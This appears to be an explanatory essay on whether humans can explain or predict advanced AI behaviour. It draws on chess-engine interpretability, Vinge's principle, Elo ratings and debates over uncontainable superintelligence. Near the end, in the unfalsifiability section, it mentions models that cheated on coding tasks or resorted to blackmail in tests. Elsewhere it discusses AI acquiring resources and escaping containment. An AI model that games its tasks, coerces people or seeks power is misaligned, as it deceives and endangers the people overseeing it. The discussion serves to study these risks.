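# The limits of human explanations of advanced AI behaviour

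## What would count as explaining what an AI did?

Explaining the behaviour of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means saying why it produced one output, or took one action, and not another. Engineers want explanations when a system fails, and investigators want them after an accident. Forecasters of advanced AI are asked for them in advance, when sceptics want to know exactly how a machine would do what the forecasters say it might do. Programmers could usually explain older software by pointing to lines of code. Most current AI systems run on neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data and is much harder to explain. Some people also argue that for highly capable systems, a complete explanation that a human can follow may not exist or may be out of reach. The strength of that argument depends on what an explanation is supposed to do, and people want many different things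 from one, as a single chess move can show.

### One move at four levels

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine built around a neural network. In their running example, White moves a knight to g6, where Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. A white rook then moves to h4, giving checkmate. They looked only at the part of Leela that takes in a board position and outputs a probability for every legal move, without any search through variations outside the network. They also discarded every puzzle that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, so a rough feel for chess is not enough to find the knight sacrifice.

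One explanation for why Leela chose the knight move is that it wins. That is true, and it may be all a spectator needs. A spectator could even have expected Leela to win without guessing the move, a situation known as Vingean uncertainty.

Another answer is that the plan was to give up the knight, force the capture and mate with the rook. This is correct as chess, but we can't yet conclude anything about the network from it, because the same move could have come from a crude rule about where knights tend to do well, with nothing inside Leela that corresponds to the rook's later move.

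To find out, one has to examine the network's computation. Jenner and colleagues ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then copied the internal numbers for one square, at one layer, from the altered run into the original. If this lowered the probability of the right move, those numbers carried information that mattered to the choice. In the early layers the altered square mattered most. In the middle layers it was h4, where the rook will land two moves later (counting each side's turn as a move), and in the late layers g6. They also found a component in the twelfth layer that often carries information from the rook's square back to the knight's. They set a single number in that component to zero, out of roughly 1.5 million of its type, and in more than a tenth of the puzzles the effect was large enough to lower the right move's probability from 50% to 18%. So the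 plan does correspond to something in the network's computation. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) later found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes the training that produced this computation. Leela's training games come from self-play, in which a search program tries out continuations in each position and counts how often it visits each move. The network learns to reproduce those counts. It has to match the outcome of a look-ahead search without running one, which seems a plausible reason why it learned to look ahead itself.

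Nearly all neural networks are trained in much the same way. A network is a long chain of simple arithmetic containing adjustable numbers, called parameters. This version of Leela has 109 million, and some networks have hundreds of billions, as Boge notes in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*. The parameters start out random. A training program feeds in an example, compares the output with a target, and calculates which small change to each parameter would bring the output closer to the target. It makes all those changes and goes on to the next example, many millions of times. For a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the target is at first the next word or piece of a word in some text; later rounds of training reward good answers or finished tasks. The philosopher Will Fleisher describes such systems as "trained rather than programmed". Engineers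 choose the shape of the network, the data and the measure of error, but nobody writes a rule telling Leela to check where the rook will land.

A causal story gives the events, states and choices that led to an outcome, and how each brought about the next. An account that runs from the training games through the board and the layers to the knight on g6 is a causal story. A complete explanation leaves out nothing that made a difference. For the computation, at least, a complete explanation of the knight move is easy to produce by printing all the parameters and every multiplication between the board and the move. But nobody could learn from the printout why Leela gave up the knight. It is not legible, meaning that no competent human could follow and check it in a realistic amount of time. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) compares such a printout to the map in a Jorge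 Luis Borges story that is useless because it is the same size as the empire it shows.

Jenner and colleagues offer a partial explanation, which correctly identifies some causes but leaves out the rest. They write that the components they identified are certainly not a full account of how Leela looks ahead. Their figures also indicate that what they left out made a difference. On the scale they used, disturbing the rook's square in the tenth layer had an average effect of 1.88, while the most influential of the other squares had a much smaller but nonzero average effect of 0.55.

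An explanation can also be legible and wrong. It is faithful only if it matches what actually produced the behaviour. In the first game of Garry Kasparov's 1997 match against IBM's computer Deep Blue, a glitch kept the program from selecting any move it had analysed, so it played one at random, according to one of the machine's designers. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* recounts that Kasparov took the move for deep strategy. His explanation was sensible and any chess player could follow it, but no strategy had produced the move.

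### Predicting, explaining, verifying and relying

A person who asks for an explanation may need something else. The sceptic who asks a forecaster exactly how a system would break into a bank wants a prediction. An accident investigator wants an explanation after the event. Someone given a result may only want to verify it, and a regular user wants grounds for relying on the next one. The cases below suggest that a person can do some of these four things without being able to do the others, although people tend to assume that anyone who understands a system can do all four and anyone who doesn't can do none.

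Jenner and colleagues could predict moves by the chess network Leela without being able to explain how it chose them. They trained a small statistical tool on Leela's internal numbers and used it to predict the move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same tool trained on a network with random parameters. Yet they say they do not have a good understanding of the exact algorithms Leela has learned. The evidence that the moves were good came from the puzzle collection, not the tool. The 92% figure also applies only to positions in which Leela finds the single best line.

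Sandmann and colleagues were in the opposite position. They worked out which move Leela would choose if the network stopped at each layer, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which the winning move ranked first at some layer but not at the end. The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, so anyone who knew only about it would have wrongly predicted the winning move. The explanation came afterwards: late layers shift towards safe play, and in these positions the shift overrides the solution. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal numbers to counter that shift, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong, which is good evidence that the explanation is faithful as far as it goes. But it still doesn't let anyone predict what will happen on a given board. With the same adjustment, Leela solved 519 more puzzles from a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had been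 getting right.

Verifying a move can be easier than predicting it or explaining how the network computed it. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can check that the rook on h4 gives mate, without having foreseen the knight move or knowing what happened in the twelfth layer. But the check covers only that game. Of the puzzles in which Leela lost the solution, 45.6% end in checkmate, so a player who verified one mate and then trusted the network to find the next would sometimes be wrong.

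The usual example of reliance is AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. Beisbart argues in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, October 2026) that its track record justifies us in believing its next prediction, or at least in treating it as an excellent approximation. AlphaFold 2 has predicted more than 200 million structures, while Boge estimates that roughly 300,000 are known from experiment. So for nearly all the predictions, a biologist has no measured structure to compare with, could not have guessed the shape beforehand, and cannot say why the protein folds as it does. The justification rests on checks that other people made on other proteins, and it is weaker the less the new protein resembles those. This weakness matters more for a system that constantly encounters new situations.

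### Epistemic opacity

Philosophers of science call this condition epistemic opacity. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that bear on whether to believe the output. A process is *essentially* opaque to someone if that person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. A chess player can partly reduce ordinary opacity by spending an afternoon reading about Leela's twelfth layer, but the process remains essentially opaque because no amount of reading would let the player take in every multiplication behind a move. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which he thought were too fast and complex for any human or group of humans to reproduce or understand in practice. Boge,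 with Paul Grünke, added a further level, fundamental opacity, for processes whose relevant elements no one at all can know.

Timing also matters. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, emphasizes whether the person deciding can survey the steps in time. An explanation that takes six months may serve an investigator very well but be useless to an operator who had ten minutes to decide.

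Beisbart (2021) points out in *Opacity thought through* that this definition is weak because Humphreys never settles which elements of a process are relevant. If we divide a computation into a few large steps, a person can know the result of each, so the process is not opaque. If we divide it into single additions, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each is relevant. To fix this, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek call a computation opaque when nobody can check its correctness by hand. The 1970s proof of the four-colour theorem is opaque in this sense, because a computer had to go through more than 1,000 cases. Beisbart instead proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

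For neural networks that looks like the better account. Leela has only fifteen layers, and a researcher can record everything that comes out of each one without understanding what the numbers do. Beisbart (2026), in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, treats the opacity that Humphreys described as only part of the cause. Another part is that researchers lack informative higher-level descriptions of these models. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar problem. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and it is hard to see how anyone would find the temperature in it. Physicists do have the concept of temperature, though. Nothing will enable a human to read 109 million numbers at a sitting, but if the difficulty with neural networks is a shortage of such concepts, research may supply them.

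The Stanford entry distinguishes whether people can understand AI from whether they can gain knowledge by using it. It reports that even computer scientists struggle to explain why a system gives a certain output for a given input, and why some models do so well on data they weren't trained on. AlphaFold 2 is a fairly encouraging sign that people can gain knowledge by using AI.

### Is AI any worse than people and instruments?

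None of this is unique to AI. A grandmaster who gives up a knight can describe the plan but not the brain processes that produced it, and courts convict and acquit people without asking for an account of such processes. According to Boge, makers of measuring instruments know only up to a point how their products work in detail, and rely on rules of thumb and experience for the rest. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, recalls that physicists used some Monte Carlo simulations, which calculate by repeated random sampling, even though these were in practice inscrutable. If we accepted only what we could explain completely, we would accept very little. Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, defends research that uses AI against the objection that scientists must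 be able to take full responsibility for their tools.

Networks are easier to study than people in one respect. Researchers can record every internal number in a network, change one and run the network again, which they can't do with a grandmaster's brain.

But in other ways a trained network is harder to understand than a simulation. People who write a simulation choose its equations, so they know what they put in, even if they cannot follow each run. With a trained network, Boge argues, it is also unclear what the network has learned. He cites one that sorted data from particle collisions and relied on the masses of short-lived particles. Physicists work out these masses from physical laws, but the network had extracted them from the data by itself. The physicists discovered this by removing the information and watching the network fail, which they could do because they already knew which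 quantity to remove. Leela's leaning towards safe play is a similar case. Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the puzzles that Leela loses, and on average it put 93.1% of its visits on the right move, so training on these puzzles would have favoured the solution. The leaning probably came from ordinary positions, where it is sensible, and no engineer had asked for it in the puzzles.

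People are also less familiar with AI systems than with each other. They can guess at each other's reasons with some success because they have similar minds and a lifetime of practice, but Kasparov's mistake suggests how badly this habit can carry over to machines. Humphreys also asked how humans can evaluate methods that go beyond their own abilities, a problem he called the anthropocentric predicament. This problem arises with an AI system that is better than its overseers at the task, but not with a thermometer or a colleague of ordinary talents.

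### Three forms of the thesis

The claim that advanced AI escapes human explanation can mean at least three things.

The weak form of the claim is that no full causal story is available now, though better tools could change that. This is plainly true of Leela. Jenner and colleagues have no precise description of how its look-ahead works, and Sandmann and colleagues have no precise description of how its leaning towards safe play works, even though Leela is tiny compared with the networks that run chatbots.

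The middle form of the thesis is that no full causal story is short enough for a person to follow. Each step might be simple, as in the printout of Leela's arithmetic, but there would be too many steps, and no summary would keep everything that mattered. Chess alone cannot show whether formal limits rule out such a summary or researchers have not found it yet.

The strong form holds that no human could grasp any full causal story of what the AI did, even with unlimited time and the best teachers, because the story would depend on ideas that human minds cannot hold. The strong form implies the middle and weak forms, but not the reverse, and people with good evidence for the weak form sometimes write as if they had shown the strong one. The knight on g6 does not support the strong form, because a beginner can follow the plan once the rook has landed on h4, even though a weaker network could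 not find the move.

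## Can you predict the result without predicting the moves?

According to a well-known argument, if a machine is much better than people at a task, nobody can tell a sceptic in advance what moves it will make, but a forecast of the result may still be sound.

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into the first half of this argument in his own work. He wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence, but when he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it, writing "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else". *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, quotes Vinge's account of the letter. Vinge concluded that once intelligences greater than ours exist, the world will pass beyond our understanding. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed that we couldn't predict what such minds would do, but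 thought we could still know something about them.

### Why nobody can predict every move

The encyclopedia calls the first half of the argument Vinge's principle. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play those moves yourself and do at least as well as Deep Blue. Since you don't play that well, you can't predict all its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that this applies to Deep Blue's programmers too. Anyone who writes a program that plays better than they do can't predict its exact moves without a machine's help.

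The argument is valid, but it rules out only a complete prediction. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky (2008) lists things that even a weak player can guess about Garry Kasparov's next move. Kasparov is more likely to open with his king's pawn than with the pawn in front of his king's knight, and he will not make a move that allows immediate checkmate. He probably won't leave his queen where an opponent can take it, but this guess is less safe because he may have a reason to sacrifice it.

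The argument also doesn't show that moves become steadily harder to predict as players improve. When there is a checkmate on the board, a grandmaster is easier to predict than a beginner, who may miss it. On the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare AI systems to the chess program Stockfish 17 and state that the smarter the systems are, the harder it is to predict exactly what they do (*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*). This stronger claim may often be true, but it needs separate support. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) goes further and presents unpredictability as a formal impossibility result.

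Given unlimited time, a person could predict every move Deep Blue makes by working through its calculations on paper, as a reader of the Arbital article objects. The same is true of the printout of Leela's arithmetic. But the game would be over long before the person had worked out the first move. The tool that Jenner and colleagues trained to predict Leela's moves isn't a counterexample either, because it used Leela's internal numbers and so relied on skill that the human observer lacks.

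### The same odds but different forecasts

The second half of the argument is that you can still predict who wins. *Belief in Intelligence*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, describes Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. A weak player asked to guess either man's next move would name whichever move looked best, and so would make the same guess for both. Believing that Kasparov is the better player therefore doesn't change the weak player's predictions of single moves, but it does lead them to predict that he will win. A draw or a loss for Kasparov would be evidence against that belief.

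People often predict a result without predicting the steps that lead to it. If a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, you can't predict the next turn, but you can be confident of arriving. You would be just as confident if your friend lived on the other side of the city and took a different route.

You can know more about the result of a chess game than about the moves, even though the moves determine the result. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. At each turn, you assign a probability to every legal move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. You are exactly as unsure about RandomBlue's next move as you would be about Deep Blue's in the same position, yet you would expect to beat RandomBlue and lose to Deep Blue. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, the program instead draws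 from Yudkowsky's guesses about Kasparov's moves. It plays even worse than Yudkowsky, because he would always choose the move that looked best to him.

Suppose you can narrow each move down to three candidates, only one of which is sound. You can't tell which, so you give each a probability of one third. Deep Blue searches much further ahead than you do and nearly always finds the sound move. RandomBlue finds it a third of the time, so its chance of finding it on 40 turns in a row is about 8 in 10^20. One third is the real chance that RandomBlue will draw a given candidate, but for Deep Blue it only reflects how little you know about the position.

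With unlimited computing power, you could not hold both forecasts. You would work out where each candidate move led and, for Deep Blue, raise the probability of the sound move to nearly 1. Alternatively, you could calculate each player's chance of winning by multiplying your move probabilities along every possible game and adding up the results for the games that player wins. If you had given Deep Blue and RandomBlue the same odds in every position, their chances of winning would have to be equal. You lack logical omniscience, which means knowing everything that follows from what you already know. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, but nobody knows all their consequences. So you can reasonably hold a belief about the result that you could not have derived from your beliefs about the moves.

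A move that you thought very unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the move probably has a strength you missed, and you should expect to lose sooner. How far to revise the forecast depends on the opponent's other options. A queen sacrifice that looks pointless is likely to be a trap if the player had plenty of good alternatives, but may be desperation if the game was already lost.

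Reading surprises this way can go badly wrong, because a surprising move is evidence of hidden skill only if skill produced it. Prospect's *The next move* quotes Kasparov on Deep Blue: "When I see something that is beyond my understanding, I'm afraid." His fear was sensible in general, but he mistook a move that Deep Blue had chosen at random for deep strategy. In effect, he was facing RandomBlue and reacting as if he were facing Deep Blue.

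A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay adds that you can also easily predict that you will beat someone who moves completely at random. Unpredictable moves therefore aren't evidence for either result, and we can predict the winner only from what we know of the players' skill.

### How sure can you be of the winner?

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, which rise when players do better than expected and fall when they do worse. FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), from the international chess federation, gives the formula that turns two ratings into a forecast. If one player's rating is *d* points above the other's, then

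expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. For a gap of 400 points, the exponent is −1, so the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. For a gap of 800 points, it is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. An amateur who plays Stockfish faces a gap of at least 800 points.

An expected score is not quite a probability of winning, because a draw counts as half a point, as the Irish Chess Union's guide *Basic Rating Formulae* explains. A score of 91 out of 100 could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws.

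When one player is 800 rating points stronger, the winner is close to certain, but the moves are much harder to predict. If the stronger player has three plausible moves at each of 40 turns, there are 3^40 ways to play, or about 1.2 × 10^19, even leaving aside the opponent's replies. Someone who guessed at random would have essentially no chance of naming the right one. Someone who is right 90% of the time at each turn would get all 40 moves right in only about 1.5% of games.

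The formula's forecasts have sometimes been inaccurate. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* looked at 836 games in which the gap was exactly 400 points and found that the higher-rated players scored 88.2%, slightly below the formula's 91%. FIDE reports that its commission analysed the ratings in 2023, because results no longer matched the official tables, and compressed the whole system in March 2024 to correct this. At the extremes, the official figures also differ from the formula. For a grandmaster who is 750 points ahead, ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* gives an expected score of 100%, while the formula gives 98.7%. The formula is more believable here, because strong players do occasionally lose to weak ones.

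I would not want these errors to count against the argument, though.

The errors in the chess forecasts are a few percentage points, and chess officials could find and correct them only because the forecasts were specific enough to be proved wrong.

### Explaining the moves afterwards

People can sometimes explain moves they could not have predicted, as Leela's knight sacrifice showed. Millions of people have watched commentary on the games between Stockfish and AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, and players have written books about these games. Commenters on *Expected Creative Surprises* note that young grandmasters rely heavily on chess programs in training, which suggests that they can learn from the programs' moves.

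Explaining a chess program's move is easier than predicting it because the move is already known. Before the move, a player has to compare every candidate. Afterwards, the player can try the obvious replies to the program's choice on a board and see why each fails. This shows only why the move is good chess, and some moves may have no short explanation. Still, being unable to predict a move is not grounds for saying that we will never understand it.

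A chess engine's plan is unusually easy to check because both players know all the rules. If Stockfish printed its planned line along with its answers to every reply, a patient opponent could check the whole plan move by move without meeting an unfamiliar rule.

### The air conditioner

Plans in the real world can depend on facts the observer doesn't know. *Strong uncontainability* asks how someone in the 10th century would expect a person from the 20th century to cool a house. The earlier person would understand the problem and might think of building somewhere colder or running a stream through the living room, but would not think of an air conditioner. Even with an exact blueprint, they would have no reason to expect the machine to cool anything, because it relies on facts that nobody then knew, including the relation between pressure and temperature and the use of electricity to drive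 a compressor.

An agent is strongly uncontainable if it can use facts we don't know to form plans that we wouldn't recognise as good even if it showed them to us in full. Saying that an agent can do this is a much stronger claim than Vinge's principle. A chess player who sees Deep Blue's whole plan can check it, but the 10th-century observer can't check the blueprint by looking at it.

The example is weaker than it may appear as evidence that some plans are permanently beyond human understanding. A 10th-century person could understand the blueprint after some lessons on pressure and electricity. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, which sets the same story in the 11th century, specifies that nobody runs the machine or explains how it works, either of which would help. Someone standing in front of a working air conditioner would know within minutes that it cooled the room, even without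 understanding why. A trial is less useful when the plan takes years to show its effects or when failure would be irreversible.

*Strong uncontainability* leaves open, as a separate question, whether a superintelligence could have abilities that it couldn't explain to us even after we had seen them in use, just as we couldn't explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee that had encountered one. Only a positive answer would support the strong form of the thesis.

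How likely strong uncontainability is depends on the domain. Nobody could be uncontainable at noughts and crosses. Human psychology is more worrying, since it is complicated and people keep discovering surprising ways to influence each other. More generally, people in the 10th century had the same kind of brain as people in the 20th but couldn't have recognised an air conditioner, so it would be odd if ours were the first generation with nothing important left to learn. But some domains seem well understood. Chemists can be confident that no intelligence, however great, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The article adds that the apparent absence of aliens is weaker evidence against undiscovered physics that allows faster-than-light travel, since such travel would make their absence harder to explain.

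Yudkowsky expects the unknown to matter in most cases. His unfinished article *Real is rich* gives at least a one-in-three chance that we could not contain a given superintelligence in this broad sense, unless it could do little more than report which statements follow from the standard axioms of mathematics. The figure replaces the vaguer words "almost all" and "might be", so it is better read as his view than as a measurement.

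### From the chessboard to the world

We can predict that Stockfish will beat an amateur because it chooses moves to win, has proved far better at chess than the amateur, and plays a game that gives the better player plenty of chances to win. Outside chess, any of these three conditions may be missing.

Deep Blue's programmers wrote the criterion by which it chose moves, so they knew what result to expect. In the airport example, too, the passenger must know that the friend wants to get there, can plan a route and knows the city. Nobody writes down a trained system's goal, and it is difficult to infer from behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* discusses a long line of work on how the same behaviour can fit many different combinations of beliefs and preferences. The problem gets worse when the surroundings change, because combinations that led to the same actions before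 can now lead to different ones. In that paper, Bellot, Richens and Everitt call an AI system "weakly predictable" in a new situation if an observer can prove that at least one available action would be worse for it than another. This is a weak requirement, since the observer may rule out one action and still have no idea which of the others to expect.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the preferences of a mature AI will be practically impossible to predict. That creates a difficulty for the chess comparison, because we know a chess player is trying to win. If we are confident in an AI's skill but don't know what it wants, we can predict only that it will bring about some outcome it prefers.

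Proponents of an idea known as instrumental convergence argue that many goals call for the same intermediate steps. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine. We might recognise that its superconducting cables move electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for. Similarly, a forecaster might predict that an AI system will acquire money or computing power without knowing what it ultimately wants. This differs from predicting that the system will win, and it assumes that the system pursues a goal ambitious enough to make more resources useful. The prediction would not apply to a system that answers one question and stops.

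The evidence of skill is also much better in chess. Players earn their ratings in thousands of games against each other, and nobody has a comparable rating for running a company or winning a war. Even in chess, the result is hard to predict when the gap in skill is small or unknown. After Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue in 1996, the computer scientist Drew McDermott told his students that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best humans. Deep Blue won the rematch a year later. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admits that he and many others had been wrong. He knew the field well and was forecasting only the result, but he had misjudged how fast the gap was closing.

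An AI's skill at one task may also be poor evidence of its skill at another. In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo pointed out that the algorithm behind computer chess was essentially useless for real-world tasks, and that programs which had beaten humans at Go and StarCraft were nowhere near generalising to anything else. AI models have since become far more general, so his examples no longer describe the best systems. But forecasters still need evidence about the specific task they are forecasting, because a model that writes excellent software may not be good at negotiating.

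Finally, skill helps only when it can affect the result. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, and a genius does no better than anyone else at roulette. In chess, one version of Leela can beat strong humans after starting without one of its pieces, but no player can give checkmate with a lone king.

The real world has limits of both kinds. Cell cultures take days to grow however well the experiment is designed, ships take weeks to cross an ocean, and a factory can't make parts from materials it doesn't have. Such delays can also give other people time to notice what is happening. Unlike a player in a lost chess position, they can ask for help, change the rules or cut off funding. But a skilled agent can plan around known delays, and the real world has more unexplored options than chess. Whether skill matters more in the real world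 than in chess therefore depends on the task, the time available and what each side starts with.

Vinge's principle also depends on whether you can copy the moves you predict. If you can predict a chess player's move, you can play it yourself, but predicting that a rich rival will buy every factory in town doesn't give you the money to do the same. Some powerful opponents are therefore quite predictable, because their advantage comes from what they own, and a forecaster can predict their moves as well as the result.

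### Are endpoints easier to predict than routes?

Critics complain that nobody has given a general defence of the idea that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps leading to them. Forecasts usually get worse as they reach further ahead, so anyone who claims the reverse about AI needs to explain why.

The endpoint is sometimes easier to predict than the steps that lead to it. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can predict the minute in which it will decay, but its chance of surviving an hour is 1 in 2^60, or about one in a billion billion. Chemists can often predict the stable products of a reaction, while the short-lived intermediate states are hard even to observe. A thermostat set to 20°C makes a room's evening temperature predictable, even for someone who doesn't know when the heating will come on.

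But the result is predictable for a different reason in each example. We can predict the atom's decay from the law of decay and the reaction's result from thermodynamics, while the thermostat corrects deviations from its target. These reasons don't support a general rule about endpoints. In chess, the prediction rests on a measured difference in skill. A forecaster who says that an advanced AI will reach some result needs an equivalent reason for that result, which the chess example doesn't provide.

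Good forecasts of an outcome also tend to include some predictions about what happens before it. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky next month, even without knowing its colour. A climate scientist who can't forecast the weather two months ahead can still give a range for average temperatures in 2040 as well as in 2100. If Stockfish is going to win a chess game, a second program that evaluates the position after each move should usually show Stockfish's advantage growing well before checkmate. It seems fair to ask AI forecasters for similar intermediate predictions, though not for every step.

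### How much doubt to add

A forecaster can also be wrong about which model applies. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty for uncertainty that people can't easily put a number on. Ngo's *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023) uses it for possible flaws or gaps in one's picture of the world that one can't account for directly. Ngo thinks many misunderstandings about AI risk arise because people state probabilities in two different ways. Some follow what he calls inside-view norms and report what their own model of the world implies. Others follow what he calls Knightian norms and first adjust the probability for the chance that their model is missing something. Someone who can't imagine any plausible future in which humans and aliens cooperate might give cooperation almost no chance under inside-view norms, and a noticeably higher chance under Knightian norms.

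Doubt about whether a comparison with chess holds can easily matter more than the original calculation. Suppose a forecaster reasons from chess that an AI system has a 99% chance of reaching some goal, but thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the comparison is misleading, in which case the system's chance would be 50%. The overall figure is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 89%. Raising the 99% to 99.9% would increase the total only to about 90%, because almost all the remaining doubt comes from the possibility that the comparison is misleading.

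In the discussion of *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, Soares replies that forecasters should expect surprises and widen their error bars, but don't need a special kind of uncertainty to do so. This is closer to Ngo's view than it sounds, because Ngo also asks people to estimate the adjustment and include it. Both end up with an ordinary probability that allows for mistakes in the model. Listeners need to know whether the forecaster has already made that allowance. Someone who hears "99%" and takes it for an all-things-considered figure, when it is only what one model implies, will be badly misled. The adjustment can also raise the estimated risk, since someone whose model implies that a system is harmless could be missing something too.

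### Can anyone test the claim?

The most serious worry is that a forecaster who doesn't have to say how the result will happen can never be shown to be wrong. If a critic shows that one route would fail, the forecaster can answer that a smarter agent would find another, and can repeat that answer for every route the critic rules out.

*The Futility of Intelligence* replaces "intelligence" with "magic" in sentences about what a superhuman intelligence would do, and the new sentences seem to convey exactly as much as the old ones. This is a fair criticism of some writing about AI, but it doesn't apply to the chess forecast. There, "more intelligent" stands for a rating, which is calculated from past games and predicts scores in future ones to within a few percentage points. Replacing it with "magic" would lose that prediction. A claim about AI should therefore be judged by whether its use of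 "intelligence" is tied to any measurement.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the fullest recent case that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is unfalsifiable. According to that theory, AIs trained by current methods will have alien preferences. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu work at the AI company Mechanize, and they are replying to people who told them that their work would destroy the world. They accept that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence, but they argue that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models, and have explained new evidence after the fact instead of predicting it.

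Yudkowsky and Soares point to some evidence from existing systems, including models that cheated on coding tasks or resorted to blackmail in tests. They think a theory of alien drives would lead us to expect this behaviour. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and cheating are thoroughly human behaviours and fit a theory of human-like drives better. When both sides can claim the same observations, usually neither wrote down beforehand which results the other's theory ruled out.

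Defenders can reasonably reply to the charge of unfalsifiability that a claim we can't test yet may still be true, and that the opposite claim may be in the same position. If "it will go badly" and "it will go well" predict the same things until very advanced systems exist, they are equally untested for now, and calling only one of them unfalsifiable is no reason to favour the other. This reply is a reason not to dismiss a claim, but it doesn't justify confidence in it. Someone who is 99% sure of an untested theory needs strong independent reasons, and the chess argument can't provide them unless its conditions hold for the system in question.

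The sceptic asks forecasters to name the route to the result they predict. Failing to name it is weak evidence against a forecast when a known goal, a measured skill gap and room for skill to affect the result all support it. An amateur, for example, can reasonably refuse to bet against Stockfish without knowing which moves it will play. Without that support, being unable to name a route is a good reason for doubt, because the forecast has no other basis.

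### What would count against the forecast

Ten games can be enough to test a claim about chess skill. If the rating gap between two players is 800 points, and we ignore draws, the stronger player has about a 0.4% chance of losing two or more games out of ten. If the gap is only 400 points, the chance is about 23%. Two losses in ten would be good evidence that a claimed gap of 800 points was overstated, though they would not show that the players were equal.

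One useful test for an AI system would be to block its obvious route to a result. A driver heading for the airport will turn round at a closed road and find another way. If the system keeps reaching the same result after researchers change its starting point or remove its usual method, it is reasonable to predict the result without predicting the route. If it stops trying or pursues something else, there is much less support for the prediction, at least for that system and that kind of task.

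Researchers could also check whether results improve with skill. If they do, systems with better records should win more often against the same opposition on a task with measurable outcomes. If the advantage levels off while the systems keep improving at other things, the task may be more like noughts and crosses, where extra skill soon stops helping, than like chess. Researchers could vary the conditions too. If doubling the waiting time or halving the budget removes a strong system's lead, a forecast that ignores delays and resources is wrong for that task.

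Another test is to have experts record which of a system's choices they consider mistakes before anyone knows the outcome. If those choices work out better than the experts' own recommendations, the system probably took into account something the experts had missed. If most of them turn out to be mistakes, the system is closer to RandomBlue.

These tests can show whether the conditions behind the forecast hold as systems improve, if forecasters say in advance which results would make them lower their estimates, and by how much. The tests can't show what a system far more capable than today's would do.

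## Can an explanation be short, complete and true?

Someone who correctly forecasts what an AI system will achieve may still want to know afterwards how it did so. Several researchers have argued that for advanced AI, finding this out will sometimes be impossible, and some have offered proofs. A proof would matter most for the middle form of the thesis, which holds that no full causal story is short enough for a person to follow. If that were proved, better tools could not produce such a story.

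### Unexplainable and incomprehensible decisions

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, made two claims about superintelligent systems. Unexplainability means that for certain decisions, nobody can give an explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that for certain decisions, no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation. The two definitions rule out almost the same thing and differ mainly in emphasis, with the first concerning what the system can tell people and the second what people can understand.

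His example is a neural network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to approve or refuse a mortgage. Listing all hundred facts with the network's parameters would be accurate but useless. Naming the two most important facts would be easy to follow but would leave out the other 98, which also contributed. This difficulty arises for some decisions but not all. If an applicant's income is so low that no change in the other 99 facts would have led to approval, saying so is a short and entirely accurate explanation of the refusal. A borderline applicant might need a much longer one.

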